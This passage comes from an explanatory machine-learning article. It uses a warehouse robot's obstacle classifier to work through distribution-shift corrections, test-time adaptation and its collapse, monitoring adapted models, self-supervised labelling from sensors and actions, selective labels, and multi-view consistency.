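which is 78 here. If only two home patches were dark, each would get a weight of 250, and n_eff would be 8. One wrong label among those two would change a quarter of the weighted data. If no home patch was dark, no weights can make up for it. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) ties this to the average squared weight, which limits the variance of the weighted loss and determines the effective sample size.

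Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general settings, an accurate estimate needs about exp(D) examples. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the new data. If a feature follows a bell curve and its average moves by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. With ten such features, all independent, D is 5 and the estimate needs about 150 examples, which is a manageable number. With 32 features, D is 16 and the estimate needs about nine million examples.

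Many of those features may have nothing to do with whether a patch is blocked. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore proposes learning a smaller set of features that keeps the information needed for the prediction, then computing the weights from that set. It proves that these weights give a smaller error than weights computed from the original inputs, under conditions that include the smaller set keeping all of that information.

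Another difficulty is that a large network that can fit every home label exactly will do so whatever the importance weights are. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small study, found that these weights affected a network's predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs mainly early in training. Its separate experiment on covariate shift was inconclusive.

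### Correcting for more frequent obstacles

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the class, and the operator can calculate them from the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues start, as in their shift test, from the fact that the hit rate and the rate of false flags stay the same. If ŷ is the classifier's answer, this means that q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), and adding up over the classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ,y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

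The operator knows q(ŷ) from the new flags and p(ŷ,y) from the labelled home test, so only the weights are unknown. For the warehouse there are two equations, one for flagged patches and one for unflagged ones:

0.054 w(blocked) + 0.047 w(free) = 0.140

0.006 w(blocked) + 0.893 w(free) = 0.860

The solution is w(blocked) = 1.76 and w(free) = 0.95. Multiplying the 60 blocked home patches by 1.76 gives 106, the figure in the "more obstacles" explanation. The 95% interval, which accounts for sampling error in both the home test and the new flags, is about 75 to 137. Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class, so the bound is loose when a class is rare.

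The operator can use the weights to retrain the classifier or just to adjust its outputs. The adjustment multiplies the odds that a patch is blocked by 1.76/0.95, or about 1.86. A patch that the classifier rates 35% likely to be blocked is now 50% likely to be, so the robot should flag patches rated above 35% instead of above 50%.

Suppose ten home patches scored between 35% and 50%, and four of them were blocked. Suppose also that glare raises the number of free patches in this range as much as it raises the number of false flags.

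| | Obstacles missed | Free patches flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, uncorrected | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| More obstacles, corrected | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Glare, uncorrected | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Glare, corrected | 2 | 97 | 99 |

If obstacles really are more common, the correction prevents most of the misses and slightly lowers the total. Under glare, however, there are still only 60 obstacles, and the correction adds 11 false flags to prevent four misses. An operator who fears collisions might accept that trade, but that operator should already have set the limit below 50% at home, and the correction would again push it too low for the actual number of obstacles.

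A wrong correction is more dangerous when flags become rarer. Suppose the classifier catches only 30 of 60 obstacles in dim light and still flags 47 free patches. If we assume label shift, the 77 flags imply 32 obstacles per 1,000 patches. The corrected robot would then raise its threshold for flagging a patch to 66%, making it less cautious when it is already missing half of the obstacles.

### Training on unlabelled photographs

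Test-time adaptation updates a model in use with unlabelled inputs alone. An early and influential method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed to make a network's predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to class c. A prediction of 60% free and 40% blocked has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20.

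Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a scale and adds a shift. Tent recalculates the mean and standard deviation from each new batch of inputs, so a uniformly brighter photograph no longer produces unusual values. It then adjusts the scales and shifts, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the average entropy of the batch.

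On CIFAR-10 photographs with severe artificial noise, blur and other corruptions, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recalculating the means and standard deviations lowered it to 17.3%, and the full Tent method lowered it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the recalculation. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with Tent. When a network trained on house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, its error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. Tent did worse when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, raising the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. That network was already wrong on most inputs, so making it more confident would mostly have reinforced its mistakes.

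A network's predictions can also have low entropy without being right. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts. The network can scale up all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing any answer, or it can push every input towards one dominant class, which is called collapse.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. They trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others. Adaptation helped at one of these, where 49.8% of the images were normal and the network classified 62.8% as normal before adaptation and 52.4% afterwards. At another, 49.6% were normal, but the network classified 85.0% as normal before adaptation and all of them as normal afterwards. The shift had moved many tumour images into the region that the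 network classifies as normal tissue. Tent adjusts the features but not the boundary between the classes, so it moved those images further into the wrong region.

Averages can hide this. Tent raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, from 87.4% to 87.9% over all pairs of hospitals, but on many pairs it fell to about 50%, which is chance. Nielen and colleagues' remedy, which weights each input in inverse proportion to how often the network predicts that input's class, reached 96.5% without a collapse. But tumours and normal tissue were about equally common in the two hospitals described above, whereas 94% of home floor patches are free, so the robot's operator can't assume the same gain.

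### Collapse over long periods

A robot in daily use would adapt for months. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such long-term adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption slowly gives way to another. On the easiest streams, an unadapted network classified 34.1% of images correctly and Tent 3.9%. All but one of the leading methods tested eventually did worse than no adaptation. Resetting the network to its original state every 1,000 steps gave 49.3%, better than any of the more elaborate methods.

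Later papers keep the resets but try to improve their timing. *RDumb++* (2026) notes that a fixed schedule can discard useful adaptation or come after the collapse, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each reset. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measure how concentrated the predictions in each batch are on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and the further it rises, the more layers they reset. On the hardest streams, a newer type of network classified 14.8% of images correctly without adaptation and 1.2% with ETA, a descendant of Tent. ETA reached 23.3% with fixed resets and 24.5% with Lim and colleagues' resets.

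That advantage is small, but timing mattered more in another test. When each corruption lasted for a random time, fixed resets lowered the accuracy of the ROID method from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. Concentrated predictions are an ambiguous signal, since a robot in an empty aisle should classify every patch as free, but Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and could even help. Most methods for long-term adaptation still build on minimising entropy, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), so the risk of collapse remains.

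### Following a gradual change

Self-training uses the classifier to label new inputs, then trains a new classifier on those pseudo-labels as if they were true. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows that this can work well if the data change in small steps. The original classifier labels data from just after the change began, which it still gets mostly right. The new classifier trained on those labels then labels the next batch, and so on.

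In one of their tests, a network had to classify portraits of American high school seniors by gender. They trained it on photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. In the other, a network trained on upright handwritten digits had to recognise digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

| Accuracy on the final data | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
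| Self-training on the final data only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The third and fourth methods had the same unlabelled images, so the order of the data made most of the difference. The individual images also have to change gradually. Accuracy was only 33.5% when Kumar and colleagues gradually increased the share of fully rotated digits instead of gradually rotating the digits. The method might therefore adapt to changing light as the sun moves across a warehouse's skylights, but not to an overnight move to another building.

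Errors can build up even when each step is small. In Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, the bound on the loss at least doubles with every step, and they construct a case in which the loss itself doubles every two steps despite unlimited unlabelled data. The guarantee also assumes that class proportions stay the same. In their experiments, the gains depended on regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training labels. Removing it lowered accuracy on rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%, because a network that already fits all its own pseudo-labels has little left to learn from them.

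### Monitoring a model while it adapts

A model that adapts after deployment needs its own monitor, because adaptation can raise the error rate even if the data distribution stays the same. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free monitor of Amoukou and colleagues to this case. The extended monitor counts an input as suspect if the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability, exceeds a cut-off. Tent lowers uncertainty whether or not the answers improve, so soon no inputs would exceed a fixed cut-off. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source examples and picks the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, but with a lower bound on the error rate that requires no new labels.

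On ImageNet photographs with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues also made the model collapse by running Tent with a very large step size. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, though a collapse over months would be a harder test.

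As with Amoukou and colleagues' monitor, the false-alarm guarantee depends on an assumption about mistaken suspects that only true labels can confirm. The assumption held in nearly all of their experiments with adapted models. For methods that change only the last layer, uncertainty worked too poorly to detect severe shifts, and they had to use a different score. They also point out that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, as with the robot in bad light. An operator in that position should accept more false alarms.

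Even a perfect estimate of the error rate could miss a collapse in the warehouse robot's classifier. Under glare, the classifier is wrong on 9.2% of patches. If adaptation made it call every patch free, its error rate would fall to 6.0%, and the monitor would record an improvement even though the robot would drive at all 60 obstacles. The operator could see without labels that the share of flagged patches had fallen from 14% to zero.

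## Labels from other sensors and from the outcomes of actions

Retraining the classifier for the second warehouse takes several thousand labels. The robot can collect many of them itself by driving up to a patch and finding out what is there. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed that an agent in doubt about what it perceives should gather more information. It could move closer to the person speaking in a noisy place, run low-stakes experiments such as trying a possibly dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled environment, or seek practice, for example by listening to accented speech if accents confuse it. They noted that the learning agents of the time made little effort to do this.

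Robotics researchers use self-supervised labelling, in which a machine's own sensors, movements or later observations supply the label. The machine records a reliable signal that is hard to obtain, arrives late or has a short range, and uses it to label a second signal that is easy to obtain, early or long-range but hard to interpret. For example, a robot's bumper detects an obstacle only on contact, but its camera can photograph the same spot from three metres away. If the robot keeps the photograph and later drives to the spot, the bumper reading becomes the photograph's label. A bank does much the same when it uses a default to label a loan application from two years earlier.

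In a talk on autonomous navigation, Hadsell called this near-to-far learning. One early system listed in the talk used data from the wheels to label laser readings of rough ground.

### Near sensors that label distant views

*Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes how a car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, used this method to find the road. The car's lasers covered only the ground just ahead because power was limited. Software used the laser measurements to find a nearby patch of drivable ground and located that patch in the camera image. It then modeled the patch's appearance and marked similar-looking ground farther away as drivable. Based on the race logs, the car could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

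The laser keeps supplying new examples as the car drives, so the model can adapt to changes in light or road surface without a person's help. But the method depends on distant road looking like nearby road.

Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry*, dropped the requirement that both sensors cover the same ground at the same moment. Their small robot had a camera and five forward-facing infrared sensors with a range of 5 to 10 cm. It also tracked its own position by odometry, which estimates movement from the turning of the wheels. For a photograph taken at time t and a point at distance d straight ahead, the label is

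label(t, d) = s(t′)

where s is the reading of a short-range sensor and t′ is the time at which the robot came closest to that point. If it never came close enough, the label is unknown, and training ignores it. If the robot drives 10 cm forward after taking a photograph and a sensor then detects something, the photograph gets the label "obstacle at 10 cm". With 31 distances and five sensors, each photograph can have up to 155 labels.

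Nava and colleagues left the robot alone for about ten minutes in each of ten indoor and outdoor settings. They programmed it to back 30 cm away from every obstacle and approach again, in five directions, because random wandering would have produced labels slowly. The 90 minutes of recordings gave 50,000 training examples. This count somewhat overstates the amount of distinct data, since the robot recorded about ten examples per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

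In settings the network had not trained on, its predictions generally got worse with distance. Beyond 28 cm its AUROC fell to 0.5, because obstacles that far away were above the top edge of the image. Results also varied a lot between settings.

In a second experiment, run in simulation, the robot learned to predict the colour of the floor up to two metres behind it, where none of its cameras pointed. The floor changed gradually between bright and dark, and the network had learned to continue the pattern. This would stop working on a floor with sharp edges between colours, so even perfectly accurate labels can lead a network to rely on patterns particular to the place where it was trained.

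### Labels from what an action does

A robot can also act on an object and use the result as the label. In a grasping experiment by Pinto and Gupta, a force sensor on the gripper registered whether each attempt succeeded. The robot made 50,000 attempts in 700 hours, about one every 50 seconds. Nava and colleagues compare their own data with this experiment, and their robot produced an example every tenth of a second. Outcomes are slow to collect, but they can label things that no short-range sensor measures directly.

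Few useful labels can be collected automatically from sensors. In *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2018) had a toy-sized car record its own collisions, speed and heading, then trained a network to predict these from camera images and planned movements. They found that labels recorded this way were robust but covered only a few kinds of events. They had to train a separate detector to label road lanes and doorways, and in the real-world tests a person provided the labels for training it.

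Eitel, Hauff and Burgard (2019), in *Self-supervised Transfer Learning for Instance Segmentation through Physical Interaction*, taught a robot to tell objects apart by having it push them. The robot photographs a table, pushes something, moves its arm out of the way and takes a second photograph. Software calculates how far each pixel has moved, ignoring any apparent motion of the table. It then groups the pixels that moved together and uses the group containing the point where the push began to outline the object. The software discards pushes that moved too much of the scene. The robot made 2,300 pushes, which gave about 1,500 labelled images.

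Eitel and colleagues used these images to retrain a network that had already learned from 886,000 human-labelled objects. The table shows the network's average precision on photographs of 16 new objects. Average precision measures how well the network finds and outlines objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Extra training data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 2,300 pushes, unfiltered | 42.6 |
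| 2,300 pushes, ignoring suspicious "background" labels | 47.5 |
| 2,300 pushes, filtered by two networks | 51.9 |
| 300 images outlined by a person | 53.1 |

The unfiltered labels made the network worse. Each push labels only the object that moved, so every other object in the photograph counts as background, and the network learns to miss objects it used to detect. Ignoring "background" labels where the original network had detected an object with high confidence removed much of the harm. The best filter trained two networks side by side, and each set aside the examples it fitted worst and passed the rest to the other. Even so, training on 300 images outlined by a person worked slightly better than training on 2,300 pushes.

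A robot can avoid the unlabelled neighbours by picking up the object. Florence, Corso and Griffin (2019), in *Robot-Supervised Learning for Object Segmentation*, used a robot's joint positions and depth camera to separate its arm and the object it held from the background. A network trained on images of the empty gripper, which the robot had labelled itself, then removed the gripper from the outline. Training on these outlines raised average precision from 38.1 to 49.8 on photographs of the same objects in ordinary surroundings. The robot started with each object already in its grip, so the experiment did not include grasping.

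### Invisible marks

Thananjeyan, Kerr and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need is LUV*, mark objects with paint that is almost invisible in normal light but glows under ultraviolet lamps. A camera takes one photograph in normal light and another under ultraviolet, with nothing moved in between. A simple colour filter finds the glowing areas in the ultraviolet photograph, and these become the labels for the normal one. A network trained on these labels works on unpainted objects in normal light. The equipment, apart from the camera, cost $282.

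| Task | Person, seconds per label | Ultraviolet, seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of a towel | 22.5 | 0.125 |
| Cables among clutter | 446 | 0.178 |
| Surgical needles | 40 | 0.221 |

These times leave out the painting and the arranging of scenes. For the cables, moving things around by hand took most of the time.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the paint labels with the person's by dividing the area marked in both by the area marked in either. This overlap was 0.79 for cables and 0.68 for needles, where 1 is a perfect match. The low figures are hard to interpret because a shift of a pixel or two greatly reduces the overlap on a thin object, and the error may have been the person's. In a more practical test, they calculated a needle's position from each set of labels, and the results differed by 1.7 mm on average.

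The warehouse operator could paint a set of typical obstacles and photograph them around the new building at night. This would give accurate labels under the new lighting, but only for obstacles that somebody had thought to paint.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent off-road robots learn from the ground they have crossed. In *I Move Therefore I Learn*, de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues (2025) steer a robot by remote control while it stores the shape and texture of the ground in clusters. The robot later rates new ground by its similarity to those clusters, so it learns only from passable ground. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) adds examples of hazards. The robot's path supplies the safe examples, and a laser scanner detects hazards by their shape, so the robot never has to drive into one. A general-purpose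 image model then extends both kinds of label to whole regions of the photograph. Because this step introduces errors, the system also trains on the original laser labels.

A yes-or-no label discards much of what a robot can measure about the ground. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) uses motion and body sensors to score how hard each stretch is to cross, and trains the camera network on those scores while the robot drives. *TravSUITE* (2026) also needs no human labels. In its outdoor tests, filling in unseen parts of the map and accounting for the network's uncertainty led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. Those gains come from the combined system, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

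By October 2026, robot agents were doing much of what Amodei and colleagues had proposed. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a robot by writing and revising its control programs. In one task, the robot had to insert pegs into a transparent board with clearances as small as 0.1 mm. The instructions said that the wrist camera measured depth poorly at close range, so the agent measured by touch. It closed the gripper, lowered it in steps of 1.5 mm and noted the height at which the force sensor registered contact. Touching the table at three points showed that it sloped by about 3.4 mm per 10 cm. The agent measured the top of the board at 24.7 mm above the table, compared with 25 mm in the board's design.

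It then used touch to correct the camera's estimates of the hole positions. After finding the centre of one hole by feel, it calculated that the estimates were off by 6.4 mm in one direction and 0.8 mm in the other. It applied this correction to every hole, and the next peg went in on the first attempt. This was a small example of the near-to-far method, with one board and one camera, but nobody had programmed the procedure.

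Once its program could put food into an air fryer unattended, the agent also asked the operator to move and turn the fryer for more practice. The program succeeded in every new position but one, and that failure revealed two errors, which the agent fixed.

### What has to hold

The two signals have to refer to the same place and moment. If the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and the bumper's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the camera's, every label is misplaced by 15 cm. An odometry error of 2% over ten metres shifts a label by 20 cm. Nava and colleagues suggest using only readings taken within a limited time of the photograph, which keeps the accumulated odometry error small. This also helps when objects move, because a pallet in the photograph may be gone by the time the robot arrives.

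The sensor that supplies the labels also has to be unaffected by the shift. A contact bumper works as well on a shiny floor as on a dull one. An infrared sensor measures reflected light, so it may fail in the same places as the camera. The polish that causes the glare can also make the wheels slip, which would put the labels in the wrong places. Ultraviolet marks can be confused with materials that glow under ultraviolet light without being marked, as white paper and cloth often do. A sheet of paper on the warehouse floor could then get the label "obstacle".

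Finally, the outcome has to mean the same thing as the label. *FLINT* (2026) compares three ways robots label passable ground. One marks each point where a foot landed safely, a second marks each stretch the robot drove without crashing, and a third marks anything that looks like ground already crossed. These are different definitions of "passable", but training programs treat them as the same label. The label also depends on the robot that made it. A heavy robot that flattens a bush records it as passable, but a smaller robot trained on that label may get stuck in a similar bush.

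In the warehouse, a worker might mark a sheet of plastic film as blocked because the robot would touch it, but the robot can roll over it without a jolt. The robot can also cross a cable cover smoothly, even where the site forbids crossing. If the operator labels patches by whether the robot got across, all 30 cable covers in every 1,000 patches will get the label "free", and the operator won't be able to detect the concept shift, even with thousands of labels.

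### The patches the robot avoids

Even accurate labels can mislead if the robot's decisions determine which patches get labeled. The warehouse robot drives only over patches that its classifier classifies as free. Suppose it labels every patch it drives over, and its sensors register anything it touches. The table shows the labels it would collect per 1,000 patches, at home and under each of the two explanations for the alarm at the second warehouse.

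| | Home | More obstacles | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches driven over | 899 | 860 | 860 |
| Really free | 893 | 849 | 854 |
| Accuracy on the collected labels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| True accuracy | 94.7% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

Glare raises the number of false flags from 47 to 86, but the robot steers around every one of those patches, so it collects no labels showing that they were free of obstacles. Accuracy measured on the collected labels is 99.3% before and after, while true accuracy drops by almost four percentage points. Measured accuracy also puts the two explanations in the wrong order, because it falls when obstacles become more common, which hardly affects true accuracy. Driving over patches is a good way to count missed obstacles, but it can't reveal false flags, however many labels are collected this way.

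Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects banks that turn down loan applicants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of employers, who see job performance only for the people they hire. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. The problem also arises in medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

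Retraining on the accepted cases alone can make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* constructs a simple example in which every accepted case turns out well. Because no accepted case counts against the model, retraining pushes its only parameter to the highest value allowed. Retraining a floor classifier on 854 free patches and six blocked ones would similarly push it toward calling everything free.

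Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with a procedure called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the accepted applicants or extrapolate from them. The warehouse operator could likewise extrapolate from the patches the robot drove over to those it avoided, but that assumes the relation between photograph and label is the same in both groups. Glare breaks this assumption because it makes bare floor look like an obstacle on the patches the robot avoids.

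### Trying some of them anyway

The robot can fill the gap by sometimes driving towards a patch that its classifier calls blocked, provided that chance decides which one. Suppose it tries one in ten flagged patches. Over ten days and 10,000 patches, the classifier raises 1,400 flags and the robot makes 140 trials. Under glare, about 86 of these patches turn out to be free. Each stands for ten, so the estimate is 860 false flags. Ordinary driving has meanwhile revealed about 60 missed obstacles. The estimated error rate is

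(860 + 60) / 10,000 = 9.2%

with a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points, if the patches are independent. That is narrower than the ±2.9 points from the worker's 400 labels, because the robot labels the unflagged patches as it drives. The estimate still misses mistakes such as the cable covers.

The other 54 trials end at a real obstacle. Under the invented costs used earlier, driving at an obstacle costs an average of $100 at normal speed and $10 at a crawl, so these trials would cost $5,400 at normal speed or $540 at a crawl. A worker who inspected the same 140 patches would get the labels without any collisions. Trial actions therefore make most sense where no worker is available or where only the outcome reveals the label, as with a loan.

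A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a related approach in which a résumé-screening algorithm explores instead of always choosing the applicants most likely to succeed. However, the paper has to evaluate the algorithm on past records, which have the same problem because they contain no interview results for people the firm never interviewed. Random release is much harder to defend in bail decisions, since a person released this way could commit a serious crime.

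Amodei and colleagues discuss several ways to keep such trials safe. An agent can experiment freely where even its worst action would do limited harm. For example, a drone can experiment when it is high enough for someone to rescue it. A trusted control program can veto any action from which it could not recover. A person can also approve risky actions, but the agent may need to try too many, too quickly, for anyone to review them all. In the warehouse, the operator could allow trials only at very low speed, in empty aisles, and away from people and tall stacks.

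Each of these rules brings back part of the blind spot. Patches beside a tall stack are never selected for a trial, so weighting cannot correct for their absence, and a worker has to label some of them.

Rules written in advance will also miss some dangers. Huang and colleagues report that when one robot turned on the spot, its base hit a cabinet. The agent then checked the space around the base before every move. Another robot's elbow hit a camera because of an odd arm posture, so the agent avoided such postures and recalibrated the camera. Without recalibration, every later photograph would have been slightly out of line with the robot's measurements, which could have spoiled the labels.

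### How much human work is left

Robots that gather their own data still need a lot of help. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) studied robots that learn a task from human demonstrations, practise it alone and retrain on their successful attempts. The researchers had hoped to study laundry folding but had to keep choosing simpler tasks.

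As a first compromise, the robot folded a single sock. After 250 demonstrations it succeeded only about 30% of the time, and software had to select which attempts to keep. A classifier trained to do this on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts was still wrong in about 15% of cases. As with floor patches, the label of an attempt is only as reliable as the method used to judge whether it succeeded.

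Hanging an oven mitt on a hook was easier to judge, but the robot's success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt had lain untouched for a few hours. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that handling slowly deformed the mitt. If so, collecting the data caused a distribution shift. The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, so they tied a string to it to let the robot pull it back. They settled on rigid objects, such as a roll of tape.

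Even on these easier tasks and in simulation, more than 100 hours of unattended practice brought only modest gains, typically 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes none. A few more human demonstrations usually helped more, even when the robot collected ten times as much data. One reason, similar to the blind spot in the warehouse, is that keeping only successful attempts fills the training data with situations the robot already handles well. Demonstrations that began where the robot had failed helped more than the same number from random starting points. For the warehouse, this suggests sending the worker to the kinds of patches the robot avoids or gets wrong.

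These experiments trained robots to act, not to classify images, and trained each network from scratch on a single task. Huang and colleagues' agent, built on a large language model, needed no demonstrations for its tasks on real robots. But an operator still taped down the board when it slipped, moved the air fryer between tests and told the agent to have the robot stand up before lifting a bucket.

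## Labels from many views of the same object

The warehouse robot can learn more about a patch of floor without touching it, because it photographs each patch several times as it drives past, including the patches it steers around. Moving the camera doesn't change whether a patch is free or blocked, so if the classifier calls the same patch blocked from three metres and free from one metre, at least one answer is wrong. If the robot can work out which label is right, it can apply that label to all its photographs of the patch, including those the classifier got wrong. Researchers call this multi-view consistency.

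Combining views of the same object corrects some errors better than others. Glare moves across a polished floor as the camera moves, so a patch that looks like an obstacle from one position will often look like bare floor from another. A smear on the lens stays in the same part of the photograph, so it covers a different patch of floor each time. But a cable cover looks similar from every angle, and the classifier will wrongly mark it as free in every view.

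### How SEAL labels a building

*SEAL* (Chaplot, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to improve a detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. The detector had learned from internet photographs, which people had chosen and framed, but a robot sees the same kinds of objects half hidden or from odd angles. The study used a simulated robot that moved through 3D scans of real buildings with a colour camera, a depth camera and a sensor for its own position. The method has five steps.

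1. Build a 3D map. The depth camera measures the distance to each pixel, and the robot's position and heading turn that distance into a point in the building. The map divides the building into cubes 5 cm wide, called voxels.
2. Score the voxels. The detector gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the map stores these scores in the matching voxel. When a voxel receives several scores for one class, the map keeps the highest.
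3. Reward confident voxels. A second network chooses where the robot goes next. It learns by trial and error to maximise the number of voxels that score above 0.9 for some class, so the robot keeps looking at an object until one view gives a confident answer.
4. Project the labels back onto the images. Each voxel takes its highest-scoring class if that score is above 0.9, and otherwise counts as "no object". Software joins neighbouring voxels of the same class into objects, fills small holes and deletes specks. It then traces a line from the camera through every pixel of every stored image, and the pixel takes the label of the voxel that the line hits.
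5. Fine-tune the detector, which means training it further, on these images and labels.

In one example, the detector missed a couch in two images and found it in a third. Because the couch was in the map, it got a label in all three.

Chaplot and colleagues trained the system in 25 buildings and tested the detector in five others on six kinds of object, such as chairs and potted plants. They measured AP50, the average precision when a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50%. AP50 rose from 34.82 to 40.02 before the robot had explored the test buildings, and to 41.23 after it had explored each one for a single episode of 300 steps. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with a robot's viewpoints in general, and only 1.2 points came from exploring the new building.

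Both the labels and the exploration mattered. Using the detector's own predictions as labels, instead of the map's, gave an AP50 of only 35.35 in the unvisited buildings. Map labels gave 35.43 with random movement and 37.39 to 38.90 with ordinary exploration methods.

The map also makes human labels more useful by spreading them to other views. When Chaplot and colleagues added true labels for ten images per test building and spread them this way, AP50 reached 42.63, compared with 35.14 for fine-tuning on the ten images alone.

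### Looking for confidence or for disagreement

SEAL's robot looks for views on which the detector is confident, whereas Scarpellini, Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Around and Learn*, rewarded their robot for finding objects that the detector classifies differently from different views. They measure this disagreement by averaging the class probabilities over all views of an object and computing the entropy of the average. If one view gives 90% chair and 10% couch, and another gives the reverse, each has an entropy of 0.33. Their average is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes.

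For the labels, they build a voxel map much like SEAL's but also train the detector to match the averaged probabilities. If an object looked like a chair in most views and a couch in a few, its label still includes some probability of couch.

They collected 7,500 simulated images with each of several exploration methods and fine-tuned the same detector on different labels. The detector's average precision was 40.33 before fine-tuning, and the table shows its average precision afterwards for four of the methods.

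| What the robot looks for | Detector's own predictions | SEAL's map labels | Labels with averaged views | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random destinations | 39.67 | 41.19 | 41.88 | 47.20 |
| As much floor area as possible | 39.98 | 39.56 | 40.32 | 44.86 |
| Confident detections (SEAL) | 39.33 | 43.01 | 42.38 | 44.57 |
| Disagreement | 38.66 | 45.90 | 46.60 | 48.01 |

Training the detector on its own predictions made it worse in every row, most of all on the images with the most disagreement. With averaged views, those same images gave the best result of any labels made without a person, 1.4 points below true labels. Having the robot cover as much floor as possible didn't help with either kind of map label, and Scarpellini and colleagues suspect that the robot then saw each object from too few angles.

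SEAL gained 2.7 points here, compared with the 5.2 its developers reported. Scarpellini and colleagues had to write their own version of SEAL because no public one existed, and they used different test images, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

They also tried their method on a real wheeled humanoid robot in an open-plan area and an office. Average precision rose from 55.83 to 65.62, compared with only 56.00 when a person chose the robot's destinations. The test set had 20 images, so a few objects could account for much of the gain. The result is encouraging for a first real-world test, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

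In *Move to See Better*, Fang, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler method, but only in simulation. The robot wanders until its detector is very confident about an object, then drives to 25 positions around it. The detection from the confident view is used to separate the object's 3D points from the background. A small classifier extends that separation to points visible only from other sides, and the software projects the resulting outline onto all 25 images.

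On simulated streets, the most confident detections were right 92% of the time but covered only 61% of the vehicles. After projection, the labels were right 93% of the time and covered 93% of the vehicles. The average precision of the labels rose from 64.9 with two views, which was below the 68.05 of the detector's own predictions, to 84.4 with ten. It stopped rising beyond about 20 views.

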